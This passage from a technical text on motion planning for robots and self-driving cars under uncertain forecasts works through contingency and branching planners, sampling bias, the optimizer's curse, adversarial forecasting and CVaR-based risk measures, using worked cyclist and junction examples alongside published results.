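The example also assumes that the robot, after edging forward, correctly judges whether the other car is yielding. If it sometimes mistakes a car that keeps coming for one that yields, and then goes, each mistake costs 95 more than waiting would have. The contingency plan still has a lower expected cost than waiting unless the robot misjudges more than about 37% of the cars that keep coming. A fairly crude judgement of the other driver is therefore enough here, but it wouldn't be if a collision cost 10,000.

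### Putting a number on the loss

Operations researchers have a name for what a planner gains by using the whole distribution. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution*, defined this value as the benefit of solving the problem with its randomness included, compared with solving a version in which expected values have replaced the random quantities. In symbols,

value of the stochastic solution = (average cost of the plan made for the mean) − (average cost of the best plan for the distribution)

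For the pedestrian this is 51 − 0 = 51. For the robot in the station it is 0, because certainty equivalence holds.

The left turn needs a small adaptation because the planner there used the most likely future instead of the mean. The same subtraction gives 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Averaging over both futures accounts for 5 of this, and letting the plan branch accounts for the other 3.5. An engineer with time for only one improvement can use such a split to decide which to make first.

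The expected value of perfect information is how much the contingency planner's average cost would fall if the car knew beforehand what the other driver would do. The car would then go 90% of the time and wait 10% of the time, at an average cost of 0.5, which is only 1 lower than without that knowledge. In this example, a better sensor or a sharper forecast would reduce the average cost much less than using the existing forecast better.

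Birge also derived bounds on the value of the stochastic solution from smaller problems, because the full problem was often too hard to solve. Three decades later, Maggioni and Wallace (2012), in *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, called this value the normal measure of whether a stochastic model is worth using. They examined the case where the value is large but nobody can solve the stochastic program.

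### Averaging over sampled futures

The simplest way to use the whole distribution is to run the previous section's planning loop on randomly sampled futures. *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) starts from the general form of this method, which draws n samples of the random quantities and solves the resulting approximate problem.

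Sampling is a separate source of overconfidence, even with a perfect forecaster. The planner picks the plan with the lowest average cost on its samples, and that cost may be low because the samples happen to suit the plan. Averaged over many sets of samples, this lowest cost is never higher than the expected cost of the truly best plan, for the same reason that planning separately for each future gives an average cost no higher than using a single plan for all of them.

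With 20 samples, the car in the cyclist example passes close about two times in three, although passing wide has a lower expected cost. Over many overtakes, its predicted cost averages about 2 and its actual cost about 4.7. With 200 samples, the car still passes close in about 43% of cases, because the 2% chance of a swing is close to the 1.5% at which the two plans have equal expected cost. With 2,000 samples, the figure falls to about 6%.

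The engineer can at least measure this effect with little computation. Once the planner has chosen a plan, new samples give an unbiased estimate of its expected cost, because they weren't used to choose it. It also helps to draw more samples from the dangerous futures and reduce their weights to compensate, as long as someone knows which futures are dangerous.

### Computing a plan that branches

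Sampling alone gives the car the option of waiting but not the option of edging forward and deciding later. For that, the planner needs one robot trajectory per predicted future, and a rule that stops it from using information it doesn't have yet. If future m has probability p_m, the robot's trajectory for it is ξ_R^m and the human trajectory is ξ_H^m, the problem is

minimise Σ_m p_m · c(ξ_R^m, ξ_H^m), with all the ξ_R^m identical before time t_b

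The shared part of the trajectories is called the trunk, and it ends at the branching time, t_b. Control engineers use the term "non-anticipativity constraint" for the requirement that the trajectories agree until t_b. Without it, the plan for the left turn could have the car go if the other driver will yield and wait if they won't, as if the car knew from the start which would happen.

Two calculations from the previous section are special cases of this problem. If the branching time t_b is zero, the trajectories don't have to match at any point, and the sum becomes the plan-per-future cost, which is too low. If t_b is the end of the horizon, there is only one trajectory, and the sum becomes the single-plan cost. A contingency plan lies between these cases. In the left turn, the plan-per-future cost is 0.5, the single-plan cost is 5 and the contingency plan's cost is 1.5.

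A planner that sets the branching time t_b too early relies on information it won't have in time, and one that sets it too late is needlessly cautious. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, report that designers commonly fix the branching time in advance, and warn of both problems. Some recent planners update the branching time while driving, including the one in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025), which calls this adaptive decision postponing.

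*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2026) gives detailed figures on the benefit of branching and the computation it requires. In the simulation, a car drives along a street with pedestrians on both sides, any of whom might cross. The planner controls only the car's acceleration. It looks five seconds ahead, with a one-second trunk, and replans ten times a second. Its cost function penalises hard acceleration and deviation from the desired speed.

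Avoiding pedestrians is a hard constraint on every branch, however improbable, rather than part of that cost, so the trunk must leave the car able to stop for any pedestrian who might cross. The probabilities affect only how hard the car brakes in the meantime. In one scene, the car is travelling at 48 km/h towards three pedestrians, each with a 15% chance of crossing, so the probability that none will cross is 0.61. The branching planner slows moderately and can still stop if necessary. A planner brakes much harder if it assumes the nearest pedestrian will cross.

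These are the averages over 30 simulated minutes with 80 pedestrians per kilometre, 1% of whom cross.

| Planner | Average cost | Average speed (m/s) | Planning time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One plan, stopping for every uncertain pedestrian | 93.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Two branches | 53.2 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Three branches | 48.4 | 8.5 | 13.7 |
| Five branches | 46.5 | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| Perfect knowledge of who will cross | 18.7 | 12.4 | 1.2 |

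Adding a second branch gives about 86% of the improvement that five branches give, in half the planning time. Five branches take only a fifth of the 100 milliseconds between plans. Branching has less advantage over the cautious single plan when crossing is common, because at least one of the pedestrians ahead is then quite likely to cross, so preparing to stop is often right anyway. With a quarter of the pedestrians crossing, the cost is 127.6 for the cautious single plan and 115.7 for five branches.

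The table doesn't compare a branching planner with a nominal one, though, because the single plan in the first row prepares for the worst case, not the most likely future. A planner that used the most likely future would have assumed that nobody crosses, driven faster than any planner in the table, and sometimes failed to stop. The results show that branching recovers much of the speed that worst-case planning gives up, but they don't measure the value of the stochastic solution.

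### Keeping the tree small

The number of branches in a plan grows exponentially with the number of times it branches. If another driver has two options at each of 12 steps, the tree has 4,096 endings. Several drivers make the tree larger still, since the planner must combine their options.

Some scenes need far fewer branches than there are combinations of behaviour. Ten pedestrians who may or may not cross give 1,024 combinations, but a car that controls only its speed has to stop for the nearest one who crosses, and what the others do beyond that point doesn't matter yet. Phiquepal and Toussaint therefore need only 11 branches, one for each pedestrian who might be the nearest to cross and one for a clear road. In their other experiment, the car swerves around obstacles that may be false radar detections. No such shortcut applied there, and the number of branches doubled with each obstacle.

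Otherwise, designers have to make the tree of possible futures smaller. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) lets the human driver's options branch only at a few points fixed in advance. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) samples several actions for the other car during a short first phase, then continues each branch with a single nominal prediction. If the tree splits in two at each of the first three of 12 steps and not after that, it has eight branches, each with an ordinary nominal plan for the remaining nine steps.

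Faster solvers can also help. Because the branches share only a short trunk, a solver can optimise each one separately, then repeatedly adjust them until their trunks agree. Phiquepal and Toussaint found that solving time with this method grows almost in proportion to the number of branches. With 600 branches it took 1.8 seconds, compared with 14.3 seconds for a standard solver, but the standard solver was faster below about 400 branches. A planner with five branches therefore probably doesn't need the special method.

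Zhang, Lin and Grammatico (2025) say in *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* that computation time holds back wider use of branching planners. Their solver works on the branches in parallel. With enough hardware, it also works on the time steps in parallel, by solving short stretches of the plan and joining them in pairs. It outperformed a fast conventional solver on large problems.

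### Branching on a learned forecast

A learned forecaster that outputs several trajectories with probabilities supplies most of what a branching planner needs. The planner in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* takes such a forecast, uses reachability analysis to select the futures that matter, and builds one branch for each.

*CoPlanner* (2025) uses the forecaster to produce the tree. One generative model creates the trunk, a short stretch of motion for everyone in the scene, and then the branches, several long continuations of it. *CogDrive* (2025) uses a simpler scheme with two trajectories. A short emergency trajectory stays safe under every predicted future, while a longer one follows whichever future best fits the incoming observations. This is close to a nominal planner with a safe opening move, and may suit a team that wants to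 keep its existing nominal planner.

All of these planners protect the car only against the futures in the tree. If the forecaster leaves out the cyclist's swing, a branching planner will have no branch for it. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that the guarantees such planners offer hold only for the modelled scenarios.

Most of these tree-based planners also can't choose an action in order to learn something. Phiquepal and Toussaint acknowledge this limit in their driving planner, which assumes that the pedestrian's intention becomes fully known at the end of the trunk, whatever the car does. In the left turn, such a planner would not edge forward to find out what the other driver intends, because it assumes it will find out anyway. To edge forward for that reason, a planner has to model how its own actions change what it will observe. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive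 Driving* (2026) takes a step towards this by giving each point in its tree a belief about the other drivers' hidden characteristics, which the planner updates from one point to the next. Edging forward may also change what the other driver does. Rhinehart and colleagues include this effect in their model, which they tested in simulated driving.

### When one future is enough

A point forecast is good enough when the best plan for it is also the best plan for the whole distribution, which is common. If a pedestrian is walking on the far side of a fence, the robot should do the same thing whichever way she turns. If the predictions differ by ten centimetres and the robot keeps a metre away, a slightly larger margin covers the difference. When the robot follows someone at a distance, the cost is roughly quadratic, so planning for the mean also works well.

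Replanning makes a single forecast good enough in many more cases. A car may need different plans for two futures, but if the plans begin the same way and the car will be able to tell the futures apart before the plans diverge, it loses nothing by following either one for now. For example, 100 metres before the junction, the car should approach at the same speed whether or not the other driver is going to yield. At the junction, the two plans differ from the first step. Slow robots can stop within centimetres, so their plans diverge later than a car's, and relying on a point forecast probably harms their performance less.

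An engineer can bound the loss from planning on a point forecast without solving the full stochastic problem. The planner computes the average cost of its chosen plan over all the predicted futures. It also finds the best plan for each future separately and averages those costs. No plan can do better than that second average, so the difference between the two is the most that planning on the point forecast can lose. For the left turn, the difference is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, close to the true loss of 8.5. The bound can be loose, though. For a car that passes the cyclist close, it is 4.98 − 1.06 = 3.92, although passing wide would save only 0.98. Where the difference is near zero, the point forecast is safe to use. Running this check over a day of recorded driving would show which scenes may need more than one future, and a planner could use branching plans only in those.

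## How rare events and small forecast errors become expensive plans

A planner that averages over every predicted future still relies on the forecaster's probabilities. The forecaster learns them from a limited set of recordings, so they are always somewhat wrong, and a small error in certain probabilities can make a bad plan appear to have the lowest expected cost.

### A swerve that nobody recorded

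Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of an overtaking car once in 1,000 passes. A crash costs 10,000 and slowing down costs 2. Passing at normal speed costs nothing if she rides straight. At the true rate, passing at normal speed has an expected cost of 10, so the planner slows down. It would do the same at any rate above 1 in 5,000.

Suppose the forecaster learned from 500 recorded passes. The probability that none of them contains a swerve is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. In that case, simple counting gives an estimated swerve probability of zero, so the planner predicts a cost of 0 for passing, and the car passes at an actual average cost of 10. If the recordings contain even one swerve, the estimate is at least 1 in 500 and the car slows down.

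Collecting more data helps, but slowly. An engineer would need about 3,000 passes for a 95% chance of recording at least one swerve. After 500 passes without a swerve, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which is thirty times the rate at which slowing down becomes the better choice, 1 in 5,000. To show that swerves are rarer than that, and so rare enough to ignore, the engineer would need about 15,000 passes without one.

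A neural network can learn from similar situations, such as cyclists on other roads, but averaging easily hides rare events. If one cyclist in 1,000 swerves by a metre, the average path moves by a millimetre, so a forecaster that learns one path per cyclist from squared error will predict almost the same path with or without that swerve in its data. Kedia and colleagues criticised likelihood training for this in 2023. According to *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), most forecasting methods still prioritise mean displacement error, which favours common patterns and smooths out rare hazards.

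As with the more common swing earlier, drawing too few samples can hide the swerve even when the forecast is perfect. Twenty samples miss a 1-in-1,000 swerve 98% of the time. If the planner draws 20 new samples ten times a second during a five-second approach, it draws 1,000 in total, and at least one will include the swerve in about 63% of approaches. The car would then brake for a tenth of a second, too briefly to protect anyone, and carry on.

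### How much a small error can cost

Likelihood training and the planner also have different objectives. With enough data, likelihood training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution P and the forecast Q,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

where y runs over the possible human trajectories. The planner needs accurate expected costs instead, and a low divergence guarantees those only loosely.

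The link between the two is the total variation distance, ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. For a fixed plan whose cost c(y) lies between 0 and C_max, the error in the expected cost is

E_P[c] − E_Q[c] = Σ (P(y) − Q(y)) · c(y)

Wherever P is smaller than Q, the term is zero or negative. The remaining terms are largest when every cost is C_max, and their probability differences add up to ε. The error is therefore at most C_max · ε, and swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction.

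Pinsker's inequality bounds ε by √(KL/2), with the divergence measured in natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.02 gives an ε of at most 0.1. With a crash cost of 10,000, the predicted cost of a plan could be wrong by up to 1,000. This is the argument behind Kedia and colleagues' claim that small forecasting errors lead to large planning errors. When a planner compares plans, the one it chooses can have a true expected cost up to 2 · C_max · ε above that of the best plan, twice the error for a single plan, because the forecast may understate the cost of the chosen plan and overstate the cost of the best one.

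These are upper limits, and the actual error in expected cost can be much smaller. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a swerve at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. The expected cost of passing falls from 10 to 1, below the 2 for slowing down, so the car passes. Here ε is 0.0009 and C_max · ε is 9, which equals the actual error. The divergence is only about 0.0014, but applying Pinsker's inequality to it gives a limit of about 265, almost thirty times the actual error. If the forecaster had instead misjudged how often cyclists ride ten centimetres nearer the kerb, ε could be far larger and the expected cost might not change at all.

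The tenfold error reverses the decision but adds only 0.0014 to the average training loss. A tiny improvement in the forecast of everyday riding would reduce that loss more than correcting the error would. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) similarly reports that forecasters with lower displacement error did not necessarily produce better driving.

The bound is also hard to use in practice. A forecaster's loss on test recordings equals the divergence plus the unpredictability of the people in them, and nobody knows how much each contributes. If a forecaster gives zero probability to a swerve that can happen, the divergence is infinite, although ε may be only 0.001. But the measured loss becomes infinite only if a swerve appears in the recordings, so 500 recordings without one would not reveal the error.

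### Why the cheapest-looking plan tends to disappoint

Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated cost favours plans whose costs the forecast underestimates, just as it does when costs are estimated from sampled futures. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysis in general. Suppose that several plans have the same true cost, and that forecast errors make each estimate too high or too low at random, with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate is on average 0.56σ below the true cost with two plans, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten.

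Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which works for costs with the signs reversed. Let C_i be the true cost of plan i and Ĉ_i an unbiased estimate of it. Let w be the plan with the lowest estimate and b the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

C_w − Ĉ_w ≥ C_b − Ĉ_w ≥ C_b − Ĉ_b

The first step holds because no plan costs less than b, and the second because no plan has a lower estimate than w. Plan b does not depend on the estimates, so the last difference averages zero. The first difference therefore averages zero or more, which means the chosen plan costs, on average, at least as much as predicted.

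If all ten plans really are equal, choosing between them does no harm. But the planner can go wrong when it compares them with an option whose cost it estimates accurately. Suppose ten ways of passing the cyclist each have a true cost of 5, estimated with an error of σ = 2, while waiting is known to cost 3. The car should wait. If the planner considers only one way of passing, the estimate falls below 3 about 16% of the time, and the car passes. With ten ways, at least one estimate falls below 3 about 82% of the time, so the extra options make the wrong decision much more likely.

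The effect is usually smaller than this on real robots, because the planner evaluates every plan with the same forecast. If the forecast places the cyclist too far to the right, the planner underestimates the cost of every way of passing on the left. Smith and Winkler expect such positive correlation between errors to shrink the effect. If the ten ways of passing in the example had identical errors, choosing among them would add no bias. The shared error would remain, though, and may be the bigger problem.

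The effect also shrinks when the alternatives differ more, though less quickly than the original paper suggested. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) explains that a fault in the simulation made the original figures too low. For three alternatives spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54σ, rather than the 0.22σ first published. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21σ rather than 0.05σ.

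Drawing new samples exposes selection error when the planner drew too few, but it doesn't help when the forecaster is wrong, because the new samples repeat its mistakes. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose plans of this kind usually cost about 6, with a standard deviation of 2. The planner estimates the cost of passing close at 3, with a standard error of 4, and of passing wide at 4, with a standard error of 1. The combined estimates are 5.4 for passing close and 4.4 for passing wide, so the car passes wide. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these distributions. A company with logs of predicted and actual costs for many manoeuvres could estimate them, but it will have the least data on the plans that go wrong most rarely.

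### A forecaster that looks for the planner's weak spots

Kedia and colleagues propose a more ambitious fix, which is to train a forecaster to predict the events that good drivers guard against. They argue that these events include possible ones as well as likely ones, and that drivers' recorded behaviour shows which they are. A driver who gives a cyclist room has guarded against a swerve, even if no cyclist in the recordings ever swerves.

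It sets the training up as a game. The forecaster chooses human motions that make the robot's plan do badly compared with what the recorded person in the robot's place did, and the planner chooses plans that make this comparison come out well. In the notation used earlier, with hats for generated trajectories, the game is

max over θ, min over ψ of E[ c(ξ̂_R, ξ̂_H) − c(ξ_R, ξ̂_H) ]

subject to E[ KL( P_θ(· | φ) ‖ P(· | φ) ) ] ≤ δ

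The second cost, which belongs to the recorded trajectory ξ_R, keeps the planner from freezing. The cost table for the cyclist at the start shows how. Suppose the recorded driver passed wide. Subtracting that driver's cost from the robot's in each future gives:

| Robot's plan | Cyclist rides straight | Cyclist swings out a metre | Cyclist cuts across the whole road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass close | −3 | 196 | 0 |
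| Pass wide | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait behind | 6 | 6 | −190 |

If the robot passes close, the forecaster gains most by predicting that the cyclist swings a metre. It gains nothing by predicting that she cuts across the road, because the recorded driver would have hit her too. The highest numbers in the three rows are 196, 0 and 6, and the planner picks the row with the lowest maximum, so it passes wide. The worst-case planner with the same costs waits behind the cyclist.

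The comparison also means that the planner learns to guard only against what the people in the recordings guarded against. If the recorded driver had passed close, the highest numbers would be 0 for passing close, 3 for passing wide and 9 for waiting, and the robot would copy the close pass.

The limit δ keeps the forecasts plausible. If the true chance of a swerve is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 0.02, the forecaster can raise the predicted chance to about 1.2%. If a crash has a cost of 10,000 and slowing down has a cost of 2, a much smaller chance would be enough to make the planner slow down.

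Training starts from the likelihood-trained forecaster and the nominal planner, then alternates:

```
repeat for N rounds:
    run forecaster and planner on the recordings → ξ̂_H, ξ̂_R
    planner:     gradient step to lower
                 c(ξ̂_R, ξ̂_H) − c(ξ_R, ξ̂_H)
    forecaster:  gradient step to raise
                 c(ξ̂_R, ξ̂_H) − c(ξ_R, ξ̂_H) + λ · log P_θ(ξ_H | φ)
```

The last term rewards the forecaster for keeping the recorded motion probable, and λ sets how strongly. It stands in for the limit δ but isn't equivalent to it. The limit in the formal game uses the divergence from forecast to truth, which is infinite if the forecast includes a motion with zero probability under P. The likelihood term corresponds to the divergence in the opposite direction, which increases very little when the forecast adds such a motion. For example, moving 2% of the probability to a swerve that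 no recording contains lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.02. The version in the code is therefore more useful for the missing swerve, but it depends more on λ and the network to keep invented motions realistic.

Kedia and colleagues cite a theoretical guarantee that the two players approach an equilibrium if each uses a no-regret method, which over many rounds does nearly as well as the best fixed choice. The guarantee relies on the payoff being linear in each player's probabilities, but the payoff isn't linear in the weights of a neural network, so one has to check whether training has settled.

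### What the tests compared

The first test used CrowdNav, a simulator in which a robot crosses a space with five walking people. Kedia and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes, trained on half and tested on the rest. A reinforcement-learning agent, rather than a person, supplied the demonstrations. The second test used ETH-UCY, five sets of recordings of real pedestrians. The researchers trained on four sets and tested on the fifth. The recordings contain no robot, so they treated each pedestrian in turn as the robot.

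The adversarial forecaster predicted dangerous motions, and plans had a much higher collision cost against its forecasts than against ordinary forecasts or the observed futures. The safe planner, trained against these adversarial forecasts, had lower costs than the nominal planner against the observed futures. In CrowdNav it also had fewer collisions against both ordinary and adversarial forecasts. The results on real pedestrians varied more, which Kedia and colleagues attribute to noisy position estimates and the wide variety of behaviour.

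The displacement errors, in metres, hardly changed:

| Model | ETH-UCY, average | ETH-UCY, final | CrowdNav, average | CrowdNav, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood forecaster | 0.387 | 0.947 | 0.268 | 0.371 |
| Adversarial forecaster | 0.405 | 0.950 | 0.274 | 0.383 |
| Nominal planner | 0.387 | 0.947 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Safe planner | 0.391 | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.283 |

On real pedestrians, the adversarial forecaster's average displacement error is only 1.8 centimetres higher than the ordinary forecaster's, but someone choosing between them by that measure would still pick the ordinary one.

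These tests don't separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of training on the collision cost. Only the safe planner was trained on that cost, while the nominal planner learned by likelihood to copy recorded motion. A planner trained on the collision cost against ordinary forecasts might have improved just as much, but the experiments didn't include one.

The forecasts were deterministic, so the adversarial forecaster also couldn't add a small chance of a swerve. It could only shift its single prediction towards danger, so the planner kept clear of one displaced path instead of weighing two possible ones. The people in the tests never responded to the robot, because they were either recorded pedestrians or simulated ones set to ignore it. Kedia and colleagues left for future work both forecasts with several possible futures and tests in which people suddenly change their goals.

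### Adversarial training since 2023

Later work has applied the idea to traffic, including *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025). In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) start with a driving planner called Plan-R1 and a learned model of the surrounding traffic. They label one or two of the other road users in that model as attackers and train them to make the planner fail.

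The training differs from Kedia and colleagues' in two ways. First, it compares the planner with an earlier version of itself instead of a recorded human, so the quality of the human drivers no longer limits the planner. Second, the adversary learns against a frozen planner, and then the planner learns against the frozen adversary. Alternating updates between the two throughout training took 2.35 times as much computation, and one of three runs failed. But because the frozen adversary has trained only against the old planner, it may miss new weaknesses that appear as the planner changes.

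On the hard scenes of the nuPlan driving benchmark, where the other vehicles replay recordings, the planner's score rose from 77.45 to 80.05 out of 100. On ordinary scenes with replayed vehicles, it barely changed. On InterPlan, a benchmark with more difficult interactions, the score rose from 56.64 to 58.74 overall and from 34.89 to 40.70 in rare situations. These are useful gains for a learned planner, but a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored higher on both InterPlan measures, with 69.64 overall and 45.93 in rare situations.

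Nie and colleagues also tested what each part of the method contributes. A version that minimised the average loss over the attacks scored 76.80 on the hard nuPlan scenes, slightly below the original planner. Scores improved only when training gave extra weight to the worst attacks. Another version, without the terms that preserve normal driving, scored 80.20 on the hard scenes but 88.60 on the ordinary scenes with reactive traffic, where the full method scored 90.71. Adversarial training can therefore make everyday driving worse, so a team that tries it should measure performance on both hard and ordinary scenes.

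### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Nie and colleagues weight the worst attacks with a risk measure called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which lies between the expected cost and the worst case. CVaR at level α is the average cost of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so at level 0.95 it averages the worst 5%. Its formula is

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[ max(0, C − t) ] / (1 − α) }

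If the car passes the cyclist at normal speed, only a crash has a cost. At level 0.95, the worst 5% of outcomes include every crash, so the CVaR is the expected cost divided by 0.05. The table shows the results for different forecasts. Slowing down has a cost of 2 in every case.

| Forecast chance of a swerve | Expected cost of passing | CVaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
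| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the forecaster understates the true rate tenfold, a planner that minimises expected cost passes without slowing, while one that uses CVaR at 0.95 still slows down. The drawback of CVaR is that the car also slows for events that really are that rare. If the true rate is 1 in 50,000, the CVaR at 0.95 is 4, so the car slows at a cost of 2 to avoid an expected cost of 0.2.

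CVaR equals the highest expected cost under any distribution that multiplies the forecast probabilities by at most 1/(1 − α), which is 20 at level 0.95. It therefore protects against moderate errors in the forecast, but the bottom row of the table contains only zeros because multiplying a forecast probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out the same limit. The set of distributions that CVaR guards against surrounds the likelihood-trained estimate, so CVaR gives no protection if the true distribution lies outside that set. The paper proposes starting with a set of plausible forecasts and taking the worst case over that set as well.

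Recent planners compute CVaR from sampled futures. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies it to how far a car falls short of a safe distance, and *RCSP* (2026) averages the worst sampled outcomes for a mobile robot. *RCSP* includes a proof that with enough samples, this average comes close to the forecasting model's tail risk, but the proof doesn't cover differences between the model and real behaviour. With 20 samples, CVaR at level 0.95 uses only the worst one. For the swerve, a planner using this CVaR estimate misses the danger as often as one that uses the plain average.

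*DiffCVaR* (2026) lists other drawbacks of these methods. A fixed risk level can make a robot too cautious in dense crowds, and sampling can need a lot of computation. Formulas that avoid sampling often assume that people's positions follow a bell curve, which cannot represent a pedestrian who may go either left or right.

### Risk-Aware Prediction

*RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) moves the calculation of risk from the planner to the forecaster. Its method, Risk-Aware Prediction, deliberately exaggerates the probability of human motions that would result in a high cost for the robot. An ordinary planner that averages cost over this exaggerated forecast computes the CVaR of the cost under the original forecast. A team can therefore account for risk by replacing its forecaster, without changing a complicated planner.

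The method starts with a trained forecaster of a kind called a conditional variational autoencoder. It draws a random code z from a bell-shaped distribution p, which depends on the person's past motion, and a decoder g turns the code into a future trajectory. Nishimura and colleagues freeze this forecaster and train an extra network that proposes a different distribution q for the code. The network's inputs are the person's past motion, the robot's planned trajectory and the risk level. If J is the cost of the robot's plan, the aim is to

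minimise KL(q ‖ p) subject to E_q[ J(g(z)) ] = CVaR_α of J(g(z)) under p

The condition makes the average cost under the biased forecast equal to the risk under the original, and the divergence keeps the forecast from changing more than necessary. Each training step draws many futures from the original forecaster to estimate the CVaR. It then draws futures from the biased one, averages their costs and adjusts q to bring that average closer to the CVaR. Because the condition only has to hold approximately, the loss penalises underestimates of the risk more heavily than overestimates. Training also varies the risk level at random, so the user can choose it later.

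This moves the heavy sampling from the robot to the training computer. The original forecaster for real traffic took 6 hours and 20 minutes to train on one graphics card, while the biasing network took 4 days and 10 hours, about 17 times as long.

In the main simulated test, a robot car drives along a road while a pedestrian crosses, either slowly or quickly. The planner tries to keep a speed of 14 metres per second while avoiding a short time to collision. With fewer than 16 samples, a planner that computed CVaR from the ordinary forecast produced noticeably riskier plans than one that used the biased forecast. Nishimura and colleagues then made the pedestrians 25% slower than in training, which made collisions more likely. The table gives the average collision cost over 500 episodes, with a risk level of 0.95 for methods that use CVaR.

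| Forecast and planner | Samples | Pedestrians | Collision cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary forecast, average cost | 64 | As in training | 0.23 |
| Ordinary forecast, average cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.44 |
| Ordinary forecast, CVaR in the planner | 64 | 25% slower | 0.37 |
| Biased forecast, average cost | 64 | 25% slower | 0.34 |
| Ordinary forecast, CVaR in the planner | 1 | 25% slower | 0.46 |
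| Biased forecast, average cost | 1 | 25% slower | 0.34 |

With 64 samples, the two ways of handling risk perform about equally well, since their margins of error of 0.02 overlap. The biased forecast helps mainly with one sample, when CVaR in the planner has no effect. Its main benefit is therefore that it saves computing time. The biased forecast removed only about half of the damage from the slower pedestrians, and the car kept to its desired speed slightly less well.

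The test on real traffic, using Waymo's public motion dataset, did not include a planner. The biased forecasts had roughly the right average cost. Up to a risk level of 0.95, the average error in the risk estimate was close to zero, although individual estimates were off by 0.43 at that level. The final displacement error rose from 13.06 to 15.33 metres, as expected from a deliberately biased forecaster. The biased forecast is therefore unsuitable for anything that needs the most likely future, and displacement error is not a suitable measure of its quality.

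In that test, the biasing network didn't receive the robot's plan, because that would have given it information from the future. It had to predict the plan, and when the prediction was wrong, it exaggerated the wrong danger. Nishimura and colleagues also forecast each person separately, which leaves out how people avoid one another and makes the forecasts too pessimistic.

A more serious limit for the cyclist example is that the network may still underestimate risk at levels close to 1. Nishimura and colleagues warn that the method may not suit catastrophes of extremely low probability. The frozen decoder adds to this problem because the biasing network can make a rare trajectory common only if the decoder can produce it, and a decoder trained on 500 passes without a swerve may not be able to. Kedia and colleagues' forecaster can at least learn from the room that drivers give cyclists.

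Other methods add caution without rebuilding the planner. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), which deals with robots that can't observe everything they need to know, replaces the cost at each time step with its CVaR. This can underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory when bad steps tend to follow one another, as they do when a car is stuck beside a drifting cyclist. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) computes the CVaR of the gap between vehicles over sampled futures, then calibrates the whole procedure against what other road users actually did. The calibration addresses errors in the forecaster, which CVaR alone doesn't.

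### Training the forecaster on the cost of decisions

A more direct way to address the mismatch of objectives is to score the forecaster by the decisions it leads to, which researchers call decision-focused learning. In the cyclist example, this method would heavily penalise any forecast error that makes the car pass when it should slow down, but would not penalise an error that leaves the decision unchanged.

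Most of this work predicts a single value for each unknown quantity. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) extends the approach to forecasters that produce many samples, for planners that average their cost over the whole distribution. It also checks whether the forecaster correctly predicts the cost of decisions based on its forecasts, a direct test for overconfidence. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to give extra weight in training to the examples with the worst decisions, and keeps an ordinary optimiser for the decision itself. This substantially reduced losses in the worst cases in tests on packing, investment, routes and scheduling, but the tests did not include human motion.

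Researchers in traffic forecasting have mostly used simpler methods. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) describes forecasters that take a measure of risk as an extra input, build it into the links between road users, or are trained with a loss that includes the likelihood and severity of a collision. The paper criticises these methods for treating risk as an add-on and not modelling how it develops over the following seconds.

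Changing the loss makes better use of the dangerous events in the recordings, because a single swerve can then count for far more than an ordinary pass. But it doesn't help with the 61% of datasets that contain no swerve. For those, evidence of the danger has to come from other sources, such as crash records, staged tests or the behaviour of careful drivers.

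## People who react to the robot's own plan

Most of the forecasters described so far predict what people will do without taking the robot's plan into account. But drivers brake when a car pulls out in front of them, and pedestrians step aside for a robot that keeps coming. A planner that ignores these reactions can be far too cautious, and some of the obvious ways of including them make it far too aggressive.

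### Three forecasts for the same plan

A robot car on a slip road needs to move into a gap in a slow, dense lane. Suppose the driver behind the gap slows down 80% of the time if a car starts to move in, and never slows down otherwise. In the recordings, only 10% of cars in this position started to move in. There are three ways to forecast whether the driver will slow down.

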